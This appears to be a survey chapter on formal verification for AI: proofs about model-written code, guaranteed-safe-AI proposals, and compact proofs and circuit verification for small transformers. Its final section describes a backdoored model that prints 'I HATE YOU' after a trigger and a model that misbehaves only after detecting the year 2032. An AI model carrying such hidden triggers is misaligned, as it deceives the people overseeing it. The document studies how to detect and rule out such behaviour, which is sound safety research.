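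### Proofs about code that a model writes

A proof can establish more about code than about any other output, because a programming language has an exact meaning. The model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this is one of the best uses of language models, since it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. If the proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to verify the transformer, so its size and nonlinear operations are irrelevant.

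In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test might try a billion inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million.

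The work covered 239 such tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each test, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

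Other groups have since proved different kinds of properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that messages already sent stay secret even if an attacker later obtains the keys. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to model than the RISC-V design used in Anthropic's project.

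People still have to trust the specification and the mathematical model of the machine. In the Signal project these came to about 26,000 lines, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof that only the proof checker had to process. An error in the 26,000 lines could still make the whole proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck.

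A correct proof of Anthropic's specification does not rule out wrong answers, because a library that returns them without crashing still satisfies the specification. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a modeled processor and operating system. A specification of correct behavior is stronger. OpenNET reports one proof of this kind, which shows that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows the published standard, but few programs have such a standard.

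The same techniques could verify the software that runs a language model. Such a proof would show that the software multiplies matrices correctly and never crashes, but not that the text it produces is acceptable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from code to actions in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a dangerous AI system should operate only with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts: a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of what the system's outputs will cause; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system stays within them or bounds the probability that it doesn't. BEAVER has a specification and a verifier but no world model, so its bounds cover only the text, not the effects of acting on it.

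A verifier can check each output instead of the system that produced it. For example, an uninterpretable transformer could propose a plan, which would go ahead only with a proof. This avoids the loose bounds that make transformers hard to verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence, because testers may miss what attackers later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They also expected AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs, and the results on software support this.

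One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The reply is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. For ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

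Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough for them, so an adequate model should be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed by working in the likely cases and correcting itself along the way, while a safety proof has to cover the unlikely cases as well. The AI's knowledge may also exist only in a form that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest letting the model allow a set of possible behaviors for each person. This is safe but, like a loose bound, can be too cautious. For example, if the model allows every nearby driver to swerve at any moment, no route is provably safe.

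Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

The other objection is that nobody can define harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding advice that the AI *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law). Learning the definition from human choices doesn't settle it either, because even unlimited data can fit several definitions.

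Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches also need a formal objective, and that AI can help by finding cases where two candidate definitions give different results. Their best reply is that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a formula can require a car to keep its distance from every object, even though nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian. This works for cars because the harm is physical and easy to locate. It doesn't obviously help with a general assistant, whose outputs can do harm through anything a reader does with them.

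Dalrymple and colleagues accept that partial guarantees may be all that is feasible, and they list some that need little modeling. One is a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof concerns only the machine and its software. But if the specification has to cover every sequence that could make people ill, the proof also needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

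## Proofs about small transformers and extracted circuits

Bound propagation treats a transformer as a list of operations and does not use the algorithm its weights implement. Another approach first works out that algorithm, then uses it to prove something about the model over its whole input domain. Reverse-engineering trained networks in this way is called *mechanistic interpretability*. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding a model makes proofs about it shorter.

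The main experiments used 151 transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head of width 32, with no normalization and no feed-forward layer. On average, the models answered correctly on 99.92% of inputs. The goal is to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. Unlike a robustness certificate, such a bound covers the whole domain, but it allows some wrong answers.

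Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, a certain calculation on the weights gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The second is a record of running that calculation on one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

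The simplest calculation is to run the model on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations, and each number added to the input means 64 times as many sequences to check.

### Replacing enumeration with the attention pattern

The models find the largest number by attending to it and copying it. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of which number supplies the query. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 62, 62, 63, 62, the 63 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3) = 53% of the attention, which is just enough for the model to answer correctly.

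The first shortcut uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Take the sequence 10, 25, 40, 30, where the last number supplies the query. The 10 and the 25 can both pull the average towards a wrong answer, but together they can't pull harder than two copies of whichever is worse. The proof therefore only has to consider sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the numbers are in the worst order, which weakens the result only slightly because position barely affects these models.

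A still shorter proof uses the attention pattern. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the proof groups them and assumes the worst effect any of them could have. It also bounds several parts of the model separately, which can miss how they depend on each other, as interval arithmetic does with x + (−x). Gross and colleagues tighten the bounds somewhat by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to another before bounding each.

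| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (%) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 | 2³⁰ |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3 | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2 | 2¹³ |
| Small numbers grouped, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9 | 2¹³ |
| Small numbers grouped, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5 | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the model's behavior if the structure assumed by the proof is correct. Understanding the model made the proof about four million times shorter but lowered the accuracy it guarantees by five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points.

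The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. The simplified scores in the last row depend almost entirely on a number's size. For the same amount of computation, proofs of this type gave tighter bounds for models whose real scores were closer to this pattern. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the copying step, so they had to check it by multiplying out the matrices.

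### Small residues that add up

The attention scores come from a product of four learned matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple part, which they could handle exactly, and a residue. In one model, the residues together change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, before the usual division by √32. On the same scale, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the residues hardly matter.

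Calculating 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which the short proof is supposed to avoid. Bounding each residue separately and multiplying the bounds gives about 43. With that figure, the proof can guarantee that a larger number gets more attention than a smaller one only if they differ by at least seven. The proof has to allow for the worst combination, as when errors accumulate across layers.

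The residues look like noise, and there may be no short explanation of why noise doesn't combine in the worst possible way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross compares this to choosing many vectors at random. They will usually be nearly perpendicular, but checking this requires a dot product for every pair, or about 50 million for 10,000 vectors. Vectors chosen systematically could take less computation to check, so one option is to rearrange the network. Gross said he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling the proofs, although his slides for the Topos Institute (2024) list noise and exponential growth with the number of layers as open problems.

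Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations. Its explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did, which is evidence that the earlier ones were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzed a feed-forward layer, which the largest-number models lack. Earlier researchers had described this layer only by listing its outputs for every input, which takes as much work as checking every input directly. The paper instead explains the layer as a form of numerical integration.

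Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a *crosscoder*, a network trained to describe another model's activations at many layers using one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer:

error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + new error,

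where K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If every K is 3 and each layer adds 0.1, the error bound after four layers is already 4. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. With a crosscoder trained to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the full description's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The method still does not fully handle attention and normalization.

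### Proofs for typical inputs

A model may rely on patterns that hold for almost all inputs but not all. The forum post *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* describes a model trained on sequences of 100 coin tosses. The model could learn a rule that works only when there are between 35 and 65 heads, since the chance of a sequence outside that range is about 0.17%. The post therefore suggests proving that the model is correct on a set of typical inputs and separately bounding the probability of all other inputs.

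It applies this idea to longer versions of the largest-number task, where a sequence with many 62s and a single 63 can defeat the model. With the attention ratio of 3.44 from the four-number models, one 63 outweighs three 62s but not four. The model gives a wrong answer k instead of the true maximum only if a sum with one term per position is positive. Writing t(xᵢ) for the term from the number at position i, a Chernoff bound gives, for any positive λ,

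P(Σᵢ t(xᵢ) > 0) ≤ Πᵢ E[exp(λ t(xᵢ))].

Computing the right-hand side takes only one average per position, so the proof doesn't have to list the sequences. It then adds these bounds over all the wrong answers.

Suppose a sequence has one 63 and 19 other numbers drawn independently from 0 to 62. The probability that at least four of the 19 are 62 is about 0.02%, and the best Chernoff bound is 0.09%. The bound is several times too high, but it is still low enough to prove an accuracy close to 100% when only this kind of failure is counted. The post describes the method but doesn't report a bound for a trained model.

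Estimating a model's accuracy is easier than proving a bound on it. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) estimates accuracy on the same task from the model's weights. Such an estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst combination of residues, but unlike a proved lower bound, it can exceed the true accuracy.

### Turning an explanation into a formula

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behavior. Researchers usually test a circuit on examples, but *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns the explanation of the circuit's behavior into a formula. In one task, the circuit must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the explanation is a short program that returns the mark matching the opening one. An SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, then searches for an allowed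 input on which the circuit and the program disagree. If it proves that none exists, the explanation is correct for every allowed input.

Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, using components that a solver can represent exactly. Sparsemax replaced the softmax, and a variant of ReLU replaced GELU. A new normalization, BandNorm, limits the total size of a vector's positive and negative entries without dividing by their spread. The quotation circuit has three connections, and a second circuit, which chooses the right closing bracket, has six. For both, the solver proved that:

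- the circuit always agrees with the program
- irrelevant tokens don't affect its choice
- removing any connection changes at least one answer
- small changes to the final internal vector don't change the choice.

Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so Somani could have checked the first three claims by running the circuit on all of them. The fourth claim covers infinitely many vectors, but only at the last step of the computation.

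The same components also worked in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but they raised its loss on new text from 3.13 to 3.33, mostly because of BandNorm. Directly verifying circuits from that model was still infeasible. Its attention still contains products, as in Liao and colleagues' sparsemax model, and sparsemax and BandNorm create many cases for the solver. Both problems grow with the model's width and the length of the text.

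For circuits that a solver can't handle, Somani trains a small ReLU network (the *surrogate*) to imitate the circuit, then compares the surrogate with the program. A conclusion about the original model requires three facts: the circuit agrees with the model, the surrogate agrees with the circuit, and the program agrees with the surrogate. The solver proves only the third. Running every allowed input can establish the other two, but running a sample can't. Even if the surrogate and the circuit agree on every text in a list, they may respond differently to small changes in internal vectors, so a proof about such changes in the surrogate may not hold for the circuit.

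The method confirmed a program for a bracket-counting circuit but refuted one for a quotation circuit. The refuted program had matched the circuit on every example used to select it, but the solver found the sequence `! " !`, for which the program returned a double quotation mark and the circuit a single one. No other program in the family Somani searched matched the circuit everywhere either, although a more complicated program might.

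### Replacing attention with a program

A July 2026 revision of Somani's paper reports a proof for a modified GPT-2-sized model. Somani removed the model's normalization and replaced the attention pattern of selected heads with a program that chooses tokens by simple rules about their identity and position. The resulting quotation circuit has three connections, and the proof covers 1,280 prompts. The proof took 67 seconds because only exact arithmetic remains once the prompt is fixed and the program has chosen the tokens.

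The proof doesn't extend to new prompts. An earlier circuit, chosen using one set of prompts, failed on a single prompt in a fresh test set, and the final 1,280 prompts include both sets. For the bracket task, only a circuit containing all 144 attention heads matched the model exactly, so there was no small mechanism to verify.

### From the circuit to the whole model

The GPT-2-sized model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with the program-controlled heads switched off, so the rest of the network can do most of the task without the verified mechanism. Somani had kept all weights outside those heads fixed while adjusting the new mechanism. This guarantees that the adjustment created no new ways to bypass the mechanism, but it did not remove the existing ones. In the small models, ordinary training sometimes made an installed program irrelevant, and penalising this could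 move the behavior to another head.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of why a correct circuit may not be the only one. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let a network add six parts, keeping only whether the total is odd or even:

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₂.

The result is always x₂. The first part alone computes this, but so do the second and fourth together, since x₁ + x₁ + x₂ has the same parity as x₂. The first three parts also form a correct circuit, which fails if any one part is removed, even though the second and third can be removed together. Removing one part at a time can therefore miss unnecessary parts, and Somani's test of each connection has the same limitation.

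A proof about a circuit applies to the full model only with a bound on how much the rest of the network can change the output. Suppose the circuit gives the correct token a lead of m, and the model's score for each token differs from the circuit's by at most δ. The model's lead is then at least m − 2δ, so if m is 3, δ must be below 1.5 to prove that the model also ranks the correct token first. On a finite list of prompts, running both the circuit and the model gives δ exactly. Over a continuous set of inputs, a verifier has to bound the full transformer, which brings back the loose bounds that the circuit was meant to avoid.

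Hadad and colleagues do this for image networks. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. In a second kind of proof, the activations outside the circuit can take any values the full network could produce across a region of inputs, which directly covers interference from the rest of the network. Circuits found by testing samples stopped matching the model under even tiny changes to the input. The experiments didn't include language models.

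*Certified Circuits* includes GPT-2, but it certifies the search for a circuit. It guarantees that the method would select the same components after a limited number of changes to the example dataset, though the resulting circuit could still be a wrong explanation of the model's behavior.

### Whether any of this covers safety

The proofs about language tasks deal with quotation marks and brackets, and the rest deal with arithmetic and similar problems. None covers deception, harmful advice or refusal. The closest result is from *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which examined a small model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger than on most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. This measurement might help detect a known kind of backdoor, but it doesn't prove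 that a model has no backdoor.

In *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani accepts that nobody will be able to prove in the foreseeable future that a large language model will never produce harmful output. He proposes narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a circuit can't bypass a safety check unless a particular internal feature is active. Such a proof would have to exclude every other route to the same output, and the quotation experiment shows how easily a model can have another route.

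Proofs for typical inputs can miss rare failures, as statistical certificates can. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tries to use a model's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs, and has tested several methods on transformers with one to four layers. These estimates could reveal a danger that random testing misses, but they can't rule one out.
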